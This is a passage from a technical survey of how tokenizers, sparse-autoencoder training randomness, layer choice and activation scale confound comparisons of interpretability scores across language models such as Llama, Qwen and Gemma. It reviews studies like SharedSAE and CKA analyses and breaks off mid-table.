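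Chen tried this on 500 latents from GPT-2 small. When given the number of marks on inactive passages, the counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. A version that used only the marks reached 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, with only 27 stored runs, the result for this version was inconclusive. Simulation has a similar weakness. In 91.3% of Neuronpedia's activating examples, the latent is most active on the middle token, and always guessing the middle gives a correlation of 0.732.

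A cue that is present in every condition adds no variance, so van der Ben and colleagues could not have found it by changing the conditions. But scorers don't necessarily use the cues available to them. Neither of two language-model scorers followed the number of marks, and removing the cues did not change one scorer's average. When Chen cut passages at random places to hide the position of the peak, a simulation scorer reached 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents, so the descriptions do contain information. Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about the description, but that published orderings have not been shown to be wrong.

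That is less reassuring for comparisons between language models than between latents. Ranking models means comparing their average scores, and the cues may differ from model to model. In Chen's Gemma runs, inactive passages had 19.9 marks and active ones 9.2, so a Gemma question looks quite different from a GPT-2 question. Passage length also changed one scorer's simulation results by 0.084.

### Why SAEs on the same model disagree

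Even with a perfect scorer, training the SAE again would produce different latents. The 30% match that Paulo and Belrose found between two seeds is possible because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues report that reconstruction error falls early in training, while the latents are still near their random starting directions. If the latents mostly stay there, SAEs that start with different directions will also end with different ones.

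The share of latents that recur across SAEs can vary with sparsity. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if both of the other SAEs at the same sparsity level contained a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and about 3% when 256 were. All the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find. Someone who used 64 active latents for one language model and 256 for another could easily mistake the effect of sparsity for a difference between the models.

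Lim and colleagues also predicted a latent's stability from a single run. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 81.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% for how often the latent was active. Six measurements together reached 86.9%. Crowded latents tended to be more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to arrange the directions. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run needs to capture. The predictor also worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 small it did worse than chance until they rescaled its inputs.

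### When two latents count as the same

Lim and colleagues could compare directions because all their SAEs used activations from the same layer of the same model. Entry 17 of Llama's residual stream has no particular relation to entry 17 of Qwen's, so the cosine between a Llama latent and a Qwen latent is meaningless. Comparing latents across models requires some other way to define when two latents are the same.

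Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, examine three candidates for SAEs on one model. Two latents can point in the same direction, be active on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the model's output. The paper proves that the first two can disagree completely. For example, one latent might be active on "Tuesday" in emails and another on "Tuesday" in novels, with identical directions but no input in common. If the later layers are approximately linear, the third measure follows from the activity and the directions:

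causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(J d₁, J d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two directions, and J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. Since a cosine is at most 1, latents that are rarely active together cannot have very similar effects across inputs. J can also convert two perpendicular directions into the same change in output, so comparing directions alone can miss latents that affect the output in the same way.

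One-to-one matching also fails when one SAE has a single latent for something that another SAE splits across several. Suvorikova and colleagues handle this with optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. They weight each latent by its average squared activation and allow that weight to be divided among several latents in the other dictionary. Moving a unit of weight from latent j to latent k adds a penalty of 2(1 − ρ_jk), where ρ_jk is their activation similarity, and the distance between the dictionaries is the minimum total penalty.

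Suppose one SAE has a latent for weekdays, and another splits it into a latent for weekdays in emails, with 70% of the original's weight, and one for weekdays everywhere else. In the paper's model of splitting, their similarities to the original are √0.7 and √0.3, or 0.84 and 0.55. A matching rule with a cut-off of 0.7 would accept the email latent and report the other as new. Transport correctly sends 70% of the weight to the first and 30% to the second. But the total distance is still 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though neither dictionary contains anything the other lacks. A large distance between two dictionaries therefore doesn't prove that one has captured more.

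The recipe used to train an SAE can also change what its latents do. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared public families of SAEs using latents that respond to just one word. On the same base model, deleting such a latent lastingly lowered the model's prediction of that word with some families. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word returned close to its original rank 96–98% of the time, apparently because other latents compensated.

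Cho and colleagues also found single-word latents 46 times as often in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. This gap is not enough to show that Gemma represents words more cleanly, because the tokenizer, the training data, the SAE family and the detector's behavior also differ. A converted activation function had altered the pattern of activity that the detector relied on. A second detector, based on directions instead, found 2,872 single-word latents across 32 layers of LlamaScope SAEs.

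### Could the structure be stable when the latents are not?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) defends SAEs. Many concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours form such shapes, and moving an activation from Wednesday towards Thursday smoothly changes the model's predictions.

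An SAE can cover a ring of weekdays with several latents that each handle a short stretch. One run might split Tuesday and Wednesday between two latents, while another might cover both with one. Comparing single latents would then find few matches, even though both runs described the same ring. Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that it is better to compare groups of latents. On artificial data with known shapes, they recovered the right groups by looking at which latents tended to be active together or to exclude each other. They found that in practice SAEs often describe a shape redundantly and in fragments, and they warn that latents with mixed roles make the groups unreliable.

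The results on crowding make it hard to accept this as a full explanation. If runs mostly disagreed about how to divide up continuous shapes, the latents packed closely along those shapes should be the least stable, but Lim and colleagues found the opposite. A loose matching rule doesn't seem to be the reason, because matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had correlations near zero. That evidence comes mainly from Pythia-70M, and larger models may have more continuous structure. Researchers could test the defence by training several SAEs on one model, finding the groups in each, and checking whether the groups recur across SAEs more often than individual latents do.

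### What to hold fixed and what to repeat

A fair comparison of two models' scores needs the same text, passage length, random draws, prompts and judge. The SAEs should also have the same dictionary size and sparsity, and be trained with the same recipe on the same amount of text. Some settings must be adjusted for each model. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a latent as active above 0.1 on Pythia but above 100 on Apertus, because the two models' activations differ so much in size.

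Researchers then need to repeat the parts that involve chance. Five draws on Pythia took van der Ben and colleagues about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours, so there is little reason to rely on a single draw. They suggest reporting the ICC and treating anything below 0.5 with caution. Training SAEs from several seeds takes more computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE, which is still practical for a study that ranks models. By Chen's standard for the test questions, a scorer should beat every rule that ignores the description, and should stop beating those rules when the descriptions are shuffled.

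Each language model also needs its own baseline with random weights. Suppose Qwen's lead of 0.05 over Llama holds up across five shared draws and three SAE seeds per model, so the pipeline's randomness is unlikely to explain it. If a randomised Qwen also beats a randomised Llama by 0.05, training is probably not the cause either, since neither randomised network has learned anything from text. The lead probably comes from something each network shares with its trained version, such as the architecture or how the tokenizer splits words.

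## What different tokenizers do to a comparison

A model's tokenizer determines how many activations a text produces and how much text each one covers, so two models with different tokenizers can get different per-token scores even when they have learned the same things.

### What one activation stands for

One tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the split lets a model reuse what it has learned about "dog", but the model must then combine that with the plural ending. A researcher reading activations gets one vector for the word from the first model and two from the second. The vector on "dog" can't reflect the plural, because the model hasn't processed the "s" yet, and the vector on "s" starts out with almost no meaning of its own.

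When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, early layers usually gather the meaning of the whole word on its last token, which researchers call detokenization. As *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts, Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 after finding neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the model's tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

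Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced whether and how Llama 2 7B puts split words back together. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble". Near the end of the network, they compared the last piece's vector with the whole word's vector. For "poor", split into "po" and "or", the cosine similarity was 0.91, so the model had put the word back together. For "error", split into "err" and "or", it was only 0.48.

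They then copied activations from successful splits into failed ones. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the output of second-layer attention, which moves information between tokens, closed 53% of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece forward, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

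The repair can fail and affect the model's behaviour. The model predicts nearly the same next words after "ad" followed by "vanced" as it does after "advanced". But after "advance" followed by "d", it predicts "raft", as if the "d" had started the word "draft".

Busigin and Pinter found that detokenization took up the first 6–30% of the layers in twelve models from eight families. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which Llama and Qwen use, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. If an SAE reads an early layer, some of its inputs will come from words whose tokens the model hasn't finished combining, and the tokenizer affects how many. Moving to a middle layer helps, but *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that 23% of multi-token words could not be read from their last token at any layer.

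### Numbers in one token or several

Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, while Qwen 2 splits numbers into digits. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested how this difference affects a model's internals. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition, with the same architecture and training problems, and changed only how the numbers were split. They chose the splitting for the question and the answer separately, so one model might read "347" as a single token but write its answer digit by digit. They wrote every number units first, so that a model never needed a later digit to work out an earlier one.

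Probes then predicted the answer's digits from the activations at the equals sign. In models that wrote the answer one digit at a time, the probes could predict the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance in every layer. In models that wrote the answer as one token, the probes could predict all three digits by the last layer. The tokenization of the question made little difference.

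The model that used whole numbers throughout got only 85% of test sums exactly right, compared with 100% for the model that used digits throughout. Yet a researcher who probed for the tens digit at the equals sign would conclude that the whole-number model had richer internals. The digit-by-digit model did not yet need to compute the tens digit at that point, and a probe placed one token later might well find it.

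Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how the models split numbers into tokens, and 69% compared models that split them differently without saying so.

On another measure, splitting numbers into several tokens seems to produce tidier internals. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter transformers on addition and examined the vectors for the number tokens. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, a simple classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. With three-digit addition, where each number is one token, the classifier stayed near chance, and the patterns in the vectors changed with the optimizer and the random seed.

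Their explanation is that adding in groups forces the model to calculate remainders. To add 700 and 600 within a longer number, it has to write 300 and carry one. Single-token addition never requires this. The two tasks also differed in length and in the number of distinct problems, so tokenization wasn't the only change. Still, single-token addition looks cleaner when probed at the equals sign but messier in the number vectors, so a researcher's conclusion about the model would depend on where they looked.

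### Equal per token is not equal per text

Suppose a passage of 600 bytes (about 600 characters of English) is 120 tokens in model A and 150 in model B. A gap of this size is ordinary. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared ten tokenizers and found that the number of characters per token differed by about 20–50% in most kinds of text, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. If an SAE for each model has 32 active latents per token, the comparison looks like this:

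| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 120 | 150 |
| Active latents per token | 32 | 32 |
| Active latents over the whole passage | 3,840 | 4,800 |
| Active latents per byte | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Text in a 32-token excerpt | 160 bytes | 128 bytes |
| How often a latent is active if it fires once in the passage | 0.83% of tokens | 0.67% of tokens |

Model B's SAE uses 25% more latents to describe the same text, although a paper would report the two SAEs as equally sparse. The judge would also be given shorter excerpts for B. The researcher could equalise the latents per passage by giving B's SAE an average of 25.6 per token, but having fewer latents to rebuild each vector would probably lower its variance explained. Because either choice affects the comparison, a ranking that holds under both is much more convincing than one that holds under only one.

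Averages over tokens also depend on the tokenizer. If B splits long technical words into four pieces and A splits them into two, those words contribute twice as many tokens to B's average reconstruction error as to A's.

One remedy is to convert token scores to word scores. *ABLE* (2026) does this for attribution scores, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. It spreads each token's score evenly over its characters, then adds up the character scores in each word. The same arithmetic would work for counts of active latents, where "dogs" would get a count of 32 in a model that keeps it whole and 64 in one that splits it. But the method only works for quantities that can sensibly be divided and added, which rules out vectors, since adding the vectors for "dog" and "s" does not give a vector for "dogs".

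### Bits per byte

Researchers who want to compare equally capable models often match them on loss, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse and dense transformers. Loss per token is a poor basis for this when tokenizers differ, because predicting a long token is harder than predicting a short one. The usual substitute divides the total loss by the number of bytes, which depends only on the text:

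bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits of loss per token)

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that measuring loss in bits per byte doesn't remove the tokenizer's influence. They consider untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which makes the loss per token log₂ of the vocabulary size. Suppose A has 128,000 tokens and B has 32,000. Their losses are 16.97 and 14.97 bits per token, which puts B ahead. The 600-byte passage above is 120 tokens for A and 150 for B, so A scores (120/600) × 16.97 = 3.39 bits per byte and B scores (150/600) × 14.97 = 3.74, which puts A ahead. Since neither model has learned anything, the difference comes from the vocabularies. Developers usually build these by merging common strings, so even random guessing favours common text.

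The best vocabulary size for an untrained model was about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi, and 117,000 on Russian.

Bits per byte is also a weak guide to ability when tokenizers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, which Clara Meister had trained on the same documents in the same order, each with a different tokenizer. On four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, the correlations between bits per byte and score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. If bits per byte were a good guide, the correlations would be strongly negative, because lower values would go with higher scores. Two models matched on bits per byte may therefore differ in ability.

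A further proof shows that no metric can combine three properties people might want: giving its best expected score only to the true probabilities of the text, giving equal scores to models whose probabilities match on every text, and giving equal scores to untrained models. Bits per byte lacks the third property. Subtracting each model's untrained score from its trained score adds that property, but then two models that make identical predictions can get different scores.

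With random-weight baselines for interpretability scores, a researcher similarly has to decide whether a claim is about the raw score, which describes the model together with its tokenizer, or the score minus the baseline, which describes how much training changed the score.

### Lining up the activations

Comparing average scores requires only a common unit, but similarity measures and crosscoders need paired activations, one from each model for the same piece of text. Suppose model A's tokenizer splits "unhelpful dogs" into "un", "helpful" and "dogs", while model B's splits it into "unhelpful", "dog" and "s". Both produce three tokens, but pairing them in order would match "helpful" with "dog".

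The simplest solution is to use only words that every tokenizer keeps as a single token, which excludes both words in the example. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) applied this method to 7,460 first names and measured how closely models agreed on which names were similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two sizes of Gemma scored 0.899, while Llama-8B and OLMo-32B, from different developers, scored 0.667. Bangachev and colleagues repeated their experiments with the same restriction as a check, and the results were consistent with the original ones.

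Those studies controlled for the number of tokens in a word, but only for words common enough to have their own token. This excludes long drug names, rare surnames, and most text in any language that one of the tokenizers covers badly.

A second method keeps ordinary text and finds the bytes at which a token ends under both tokenizers. It then pairs the two models' activations on the tokens that end there. In the example, both tokenizers end a token after "unhelpful" and after "dogs", so the method pairs "helpful" with "unhelpful" and "dogs" with "s". It discards the activations on "un" and "dog". At each shared endpoint, both models have read the same text, though they may have divided it differently. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) uses nearly the same rule to compare how well models predict text, but chooses bytes at which a token starts under both tokenizers.

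Jiralerspong and Bricken used a third method for their crosscoder, which grows windows of tokens until their text matches. If one model has "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the procedure goes as follows:

1. Compare "1989" with "198". They differ.
2. Add the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, giving "198" and "9".
3. Compare again. The text now matches.
4. Keep the activations on "1989" and "9", discard the one on "198", and move on.

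When this works, each window ends at a shared endpoint. Because the method compares decoded text, it can also ignore small differences in how tokenizers represent the same characters. Ognev and colleagues, who extended it to four models, made it ignore capitalisation, spacing and variant forms of the same character. But the method has to work through the text in order, so in Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, a mismatch that it can't resolve ends the alignment and the rest of the text is lost. With a list of shared endpoints, the alignment could continue at the next one.

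Alignment failures are rare. Of 1,000 texts, 992 aligned fully for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Seven of the eight failures were chats, and the characters that caused problems included curly quotation marks, emojis and box-drawing symbols. Ognev and colleagues limited each window to 16 tokens and still fully aligned 11,495 of 11,504 chunks of educational web text. The average chunk had 364 to 374 tokens of content, depending on the model, and about 348 aligned positions, so the method dropped roughly 4–7% of the activations.

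The 5% loss matters because it isn't random: these methods always drop the earlier pieces of split words. Both window-growing procedures also skip tokens that contain only spaces and special tokens, including those in the chat template. Many of the chat-specific latents that Minder and colleagues found were active mainly on template tokens. A crosscoder trained on aligned windows would miss any difference that exists only on those tokens.

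The remaining activations may not be equivalent either. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last activation captures the meaning of the whole window, and the work on detokenization suggests that it usually does in the middle layers they used. When it doesn't, a crosscoder could assign a latent to Llama alone just because Qwen hadn't combined the word's tokens into a single representation.

### How quickly the shared strings run out

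*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that the vocabularies of most tokenizer families overlap, often by more than 60%, but BERT's older tokenizer shared less than 16% of its tokens with any other group. A comparison of many models can use only the strings that all of them share, so one unusual tokenizer can shrink the sample for every model.

Models with different tokenizers may have few tokens in common to compare. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) gives a model the same token twice, such as "dog dog", and records the most likely next token. It sets aside tokens that the model repeats again. For the others, two models agree if they predict the same continuation. Twelve models had 3,471 single-token strings in common, but adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens cut this to 152, a loss of 96%. Vera Zúñiga suggests comparing each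 pair of models on the strings that those two share, or using positions in bytes instead.

The main results come from comparing 19 models, which use seven tokenizers, on 3,355 shared strings. Belonging to the same family, such as Pythia or Llama, raised the average agreement between two models by 0.20, and having the same tokenizer raised it by 0.12. Agreement also identified the right family for 10 of the 12 models that had another member of their family in the sample.

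This is some evidence that tokenizers don't explain everything models in a family have in common. But the study looked at predictions, not activations, and models in a family often share training data and architecture as well as a tokenizer. Limiting the test to strings that every tokenizer keeps whole also removes the cases where tokenizers differ most, so the study probably understates the effect of tokenizers.

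As a null comparison, Vera Zúñiga also ran the same Pythia-410M weights at two levels of numerical precision, and the two runs agreed only 71% of the time. Pythia-410M agreed 64% of the time with a version trained on deduplicated text and 39% of the time with GPT-Neo-125M. Without the 71% figure, a reader might attribute all of the disagreement between the two Pythia models to their training text, when much of it could come from rounding.

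### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Isolating the tokenizer's effect requires training the same model repeatedly with different tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues did this for 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The smallest vocabulary, from ByT5, has 259 tokens and works on single bytes, while the largest have over 250,000. All the models use the Llama-3.2-1B architecture and were trained on text in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models also start from the same weights. The team merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and gave each string on it a starting vector, so "house" begins with the same vector in every model that has a token for it.

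The models answered simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and then altered versions with typos, missing accents, text typed on the wrong keyboard or unusual Unicode characters. The score is the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses on the altered versions, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.25.

TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with 32,000 tokens, had the lowest average loss, 0.17, even though much of the test was in other languages. The other 13 tokenizers ranged from 0.22 to 0.27. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster did well because it tends to split a word the same way regardless of capitalisation and spacing. Unicode styling, such as letters in circles, caused an average loss of 0.53, but only 0.11 for XGLM, whose tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones. Making the model larger helped little. With the Llama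 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had losses of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22.

Tokenizers affected ordinary test results too. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) ran the 14 models on a wider set of tests. The best and worst models' average scores differed by 4.5 percentage points, and scores on one analogy test ranged from 36% to 82%. None of the 29 tokenizer measurements they tried, such as tokens per word, consistently predicted which model would do better. This makes it hard to correct for a tokenizer's effect with a formula.

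Even these models differ in more than their tokenizers. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 GB of text with the ByT5 tokenizer but 471 GB with Gemma 2's. Training on the same text instead would have given the models different numbers of training steps, which Altıntaş and colleagues considered worse. They trained four models that way as a check, and found that the amount of text affected accuracy on the original questions but did not explain the differences in robustness. Meister instead trained models on the same documents, so their token counts ranged from 9.0 to 10.5 billion.

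A larger vocabulary also makes a model larger, because every token needs its own vectors at the input and output. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the 14 models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion total parameters. Because the tokenizers differ in method, vocabulary size and treatment of numbers all at once, comparing the models can show that the tokenizer matters, but not which of its properties is responsible.

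No published study appears to have compared the internals of these models, but a researcher could start with the two that use the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, the latter of which is also Llama 3.1's tokenizer. The researcher could train SAEs on these two models, with the same text and several seeds, and compare their autointerpretability scores. If the model with Qwen's tokenizer scored 0.05 higher, the tokenizer alone could account for a lead of that size for Qwen3-8B over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the two scored the same, the tokenizer would be a much less likely explanation. Either result might not carry over from these small base models to instruct models eight times their size.

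## Can models with different architectures be measured on one scale?

The 14 models with different tokenizers share one architecture, so layer 8 of one corresponds to layer 8 of any other. The layers of released models rarely correspond this way. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, so Llama's layer 16 has no obvious counterpart in Qwen. The mismatch can be much larger. DistilGPT-2, for example, has half as many layers as GPT-2.

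### What has no natural counterpart

The residual stream also differs in width. In the four small base models that Ognev and colleagues used, it has 1,152 entries in Gemma-3-1B and 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B. A dictionary of 32,768 latents is about 28 times as wide as Gemma's stream but 16 times as wide as Llama's. A researcher can match the two models on the number of latents or on the ratio of latents to entries, but not on both.

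In those four models, the typical length of an activation vector varied by three orders of magnitude. A model can work just as well with large activations as with small ones, because layers usually normalise the stream (rescale it to a standard size) before using it. But a tool trained on several models at once may fit the model with the largest activations and fit the others poorly.

Some models also have very large activations on a few tokens, often the first in the text. Suppose one token in 256 has an activation 100 times as long as the rest. Since variance depends on squared length, a dictionary that reconstructed only that token would explain over 97% of the variance. Ognev and colleagues counted tokens whose activations were more than eight times the median size and found none at the layers they used.

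Layers may work differently in different architectures. Standard attention gives each earlier token a weight, and researchers often use these weights to work out what an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) does. Qwen3.5-2B uses linear attention in three of every four layers. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text, so it does not directly produce a list of weights to compare. A mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts. If each expert receives an equal share of the tokens, it processes an eighth of them, and a neuron that is active on 1% of all tokens is active on 8% of those that reach it. In a dense model, the two percentages are the same.

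### Comparing whole layers

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare layers of different widths. Let X and Y hold two models' activations on the same inputs, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives the formula as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

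where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Rotating one model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of a layer's overall geometry, and warns against using it as evidence that two models can do the same tasks.

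CKA corrects for differences in overall scale but not in the relative strength of features. Suppose two models have the same 100 independent features, all equally strong, except that one feature is 100 times as strong in the second model. Their CKA is only 0.10. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can tend to zero even for models that compute the same function.

This happens because a component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows. Very strong features can therefore also raise the score. If two models share one feature that is 100 times as strong as the rest, CKA will be above 0.99 even if their other 99 features are unrelated. Two language models with enormous activations on the first token could look almost identical for this reason alone.

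Like the scores that Gröger and colleagues corrected, CKA is biased upwards for wide models when there are few inputs, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. For two sets of random activations with 4,096 entries per input, the expected score is about 0.80 with 1,024 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000. A debiased version, which can range from −1 to 1, removes most of the bias but not all of it, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes.

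### Choosing the layers

The choice of layers can create a difference where there is none. Suppose the autointerpretability scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both rise steadily from 0.60 at the input to 0.80 halfway through the network. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama but only 44% of the way through Qwen, so a researcher who compared layer 16 in both would find that Llama scored 0.02 higher.

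Matching layers by relative depth avoids this mistake, but researchers still have to choose a depth. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, took activations from halfway through each model, while Ognev and colleagues took them from about 85% of the way through. When Ognev and colleagues tried layers near the middle, the share of variance in one model that they could explain using another model's latents rose from 0.602 to 0.652.

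Two models at the same relative depth may also be at different stages of processing, since one may finish detokenization earlier. Even models with the same architecture can do a task at different depths. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained an eight-layer model from six different seeds on simple stories and a code-word recall task. In one run, four heads in the first layer did most of the recall, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers hardly affected it. In another run, removing just four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27.

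Researchers should therefore choose the rule for matching layers in advance and report results at several depths. If they instead search for the best-matching pair of layers, they need a correction like the one Gröger and colleagues used.

### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to handle differences in width, scale and tokenizer. After aligning the text, the method has four steps:

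1. Each model's own encoder converts its activation into strengths for the same 32,768 latents.
2. The method rescales each model's list of strengths to the same length, adds the four lists, and selects the 128 latents with the highest totals.
3. Each model's own decoder reconstructs that model's activation from the selected latents, using that model's original strengths. It also learns to reconstruct the activation from the other models' strengths.
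4. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone, so that the dictionary will later work with a single model.

On new text, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance when each model selected its own latents. Dedicated SAEs, each trained on one model, explained 83.1%, so SharedSAE achieved 96.6% of their performance. Ognev and colleagues also tested USAE and SPARC, two shared dictionaries first developed for images, and a standard crosscoder, which lacks the latents that a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves for each model. The table shows variance explained, with SharedSAE and SPARC running on one model at a time.

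| | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 |

Gemma-3 has the highest score with dedicated SAEs and by far the lowest with the crosscoder. Researchers who used only one of these methods could therefore conclude either that Gemma's internals are the most orderly or that they are much less orderly than those of the other models. Qwen3 scores higher than Llama and OLMo with dedicated SAEs but slightly lower than both with the crosscoder.

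Activation scale is a likely cause of Gemma's collapse. When Ognev and colleagues added up the models' strengths without rescaling them, Gemma supplied 93% of the total, while Llama and OLMo supplied almost nothing. When they equalised the size of the activations at the input instead, Gemma's share fell to 7%. Rescaling the strengths gave each model about a quarter. Including training steps in which one model selects latents alone raised the variance explained for Gemma on its own from 0.155 to 0.727. Gemma's weights were the same throughout, so the changes came entirely from the measurement method.

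The gap also depends on what the researcher measures. Ognev and colleagues put each reconstruction back into the model and checked how well it still predicted text, on a scale where 1 is normal performance and 0 is the performance with an average activation. With the crosscoder, Gemma scored 0.73 and the other models scored 0.92 to 0.94. Gemma was still last, but the gap was much smaller than the gap in variance explained.

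SharedSAE makes the models look more alike than dedicated SAEs do. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 0.061 to 0.027, which is unlikely to be due to chance because results from three training seeds differed by no more than 0.003. Gemma scores about 5% lower than with its dedicated SAE, and Llama less than 2% lower. Gemma may have more structure of its own that the shared dictionary misses, but the difference could also be another effect of scale.

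Apparent differences can also disappear with more data. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, some latents seemed specific to one model. When Ognev and colleagues extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of those latents were still specific to one model. Another 36% were shared, and the remaining 42% were too rare to classify.

The shared latents are also more consistent across models in what activates them than in what they do. A description that clearly fitted a latent in one model usually did so in the others, with a correlation above 0.9. But scores for how strongly changing a latent affected the output correlated at only 0.48 between models. A shared dictionary may therefore be a reasonable common scale for reading activations, but steering still needs separate tests in each model.

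The method also worked on Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different type of layer, linear attention. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained a new encoder and decoder for Qwen. When Qwen selected its own latents, the dictionary explained 97% as much variance as a dedicated SAE. After a version of the training that never let Qwen select latents alone, the dictionary explained only 43% as much. A reader who saw only the 43% result might have blamed the architecture.

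### A shared space, and the models left out of it

Kim and colleagues built a shared space of activations, called the Universal Activation Bus, instead of starting with a shared dictionary. The method first standardises each entry of a model's activations and removes most of the correlation between entries. An encoder for each model then maps the result into a space with 3,072 entries, and a decoder maps it back. The encoders are trained to map different models' activations on the same text to nearby points. Kim and colleagues trained the system on versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then froze it and added OLMo-2-7B by training only an encoder and decoder for that model.

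Probes worked well in the shared space. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties, including toxicity and whether a request was harmful, on the four original models together. The average AUC was 0.966, compared with 0.963 for separate probes trained on each model's own activations. The average was 0.959 on OLMo, which was not used to train the probes. But for a set of questions about social bias, the probe's AUC was only 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on the other models.

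They also trained one SAE in the shared space, with 32 active latents per token. On the same text, any two models shared roughly 24 of the 32 active latents. To test how much useful information the SAE kept, they put its reconstructions back into each model and measured the increase in prediction loss. For comparison, they did the same with SAEs trained on each model's own activations.

| Increase in loss | Llama | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 | Falcon3 | OLMo-2 |
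|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own SAE | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.128 |
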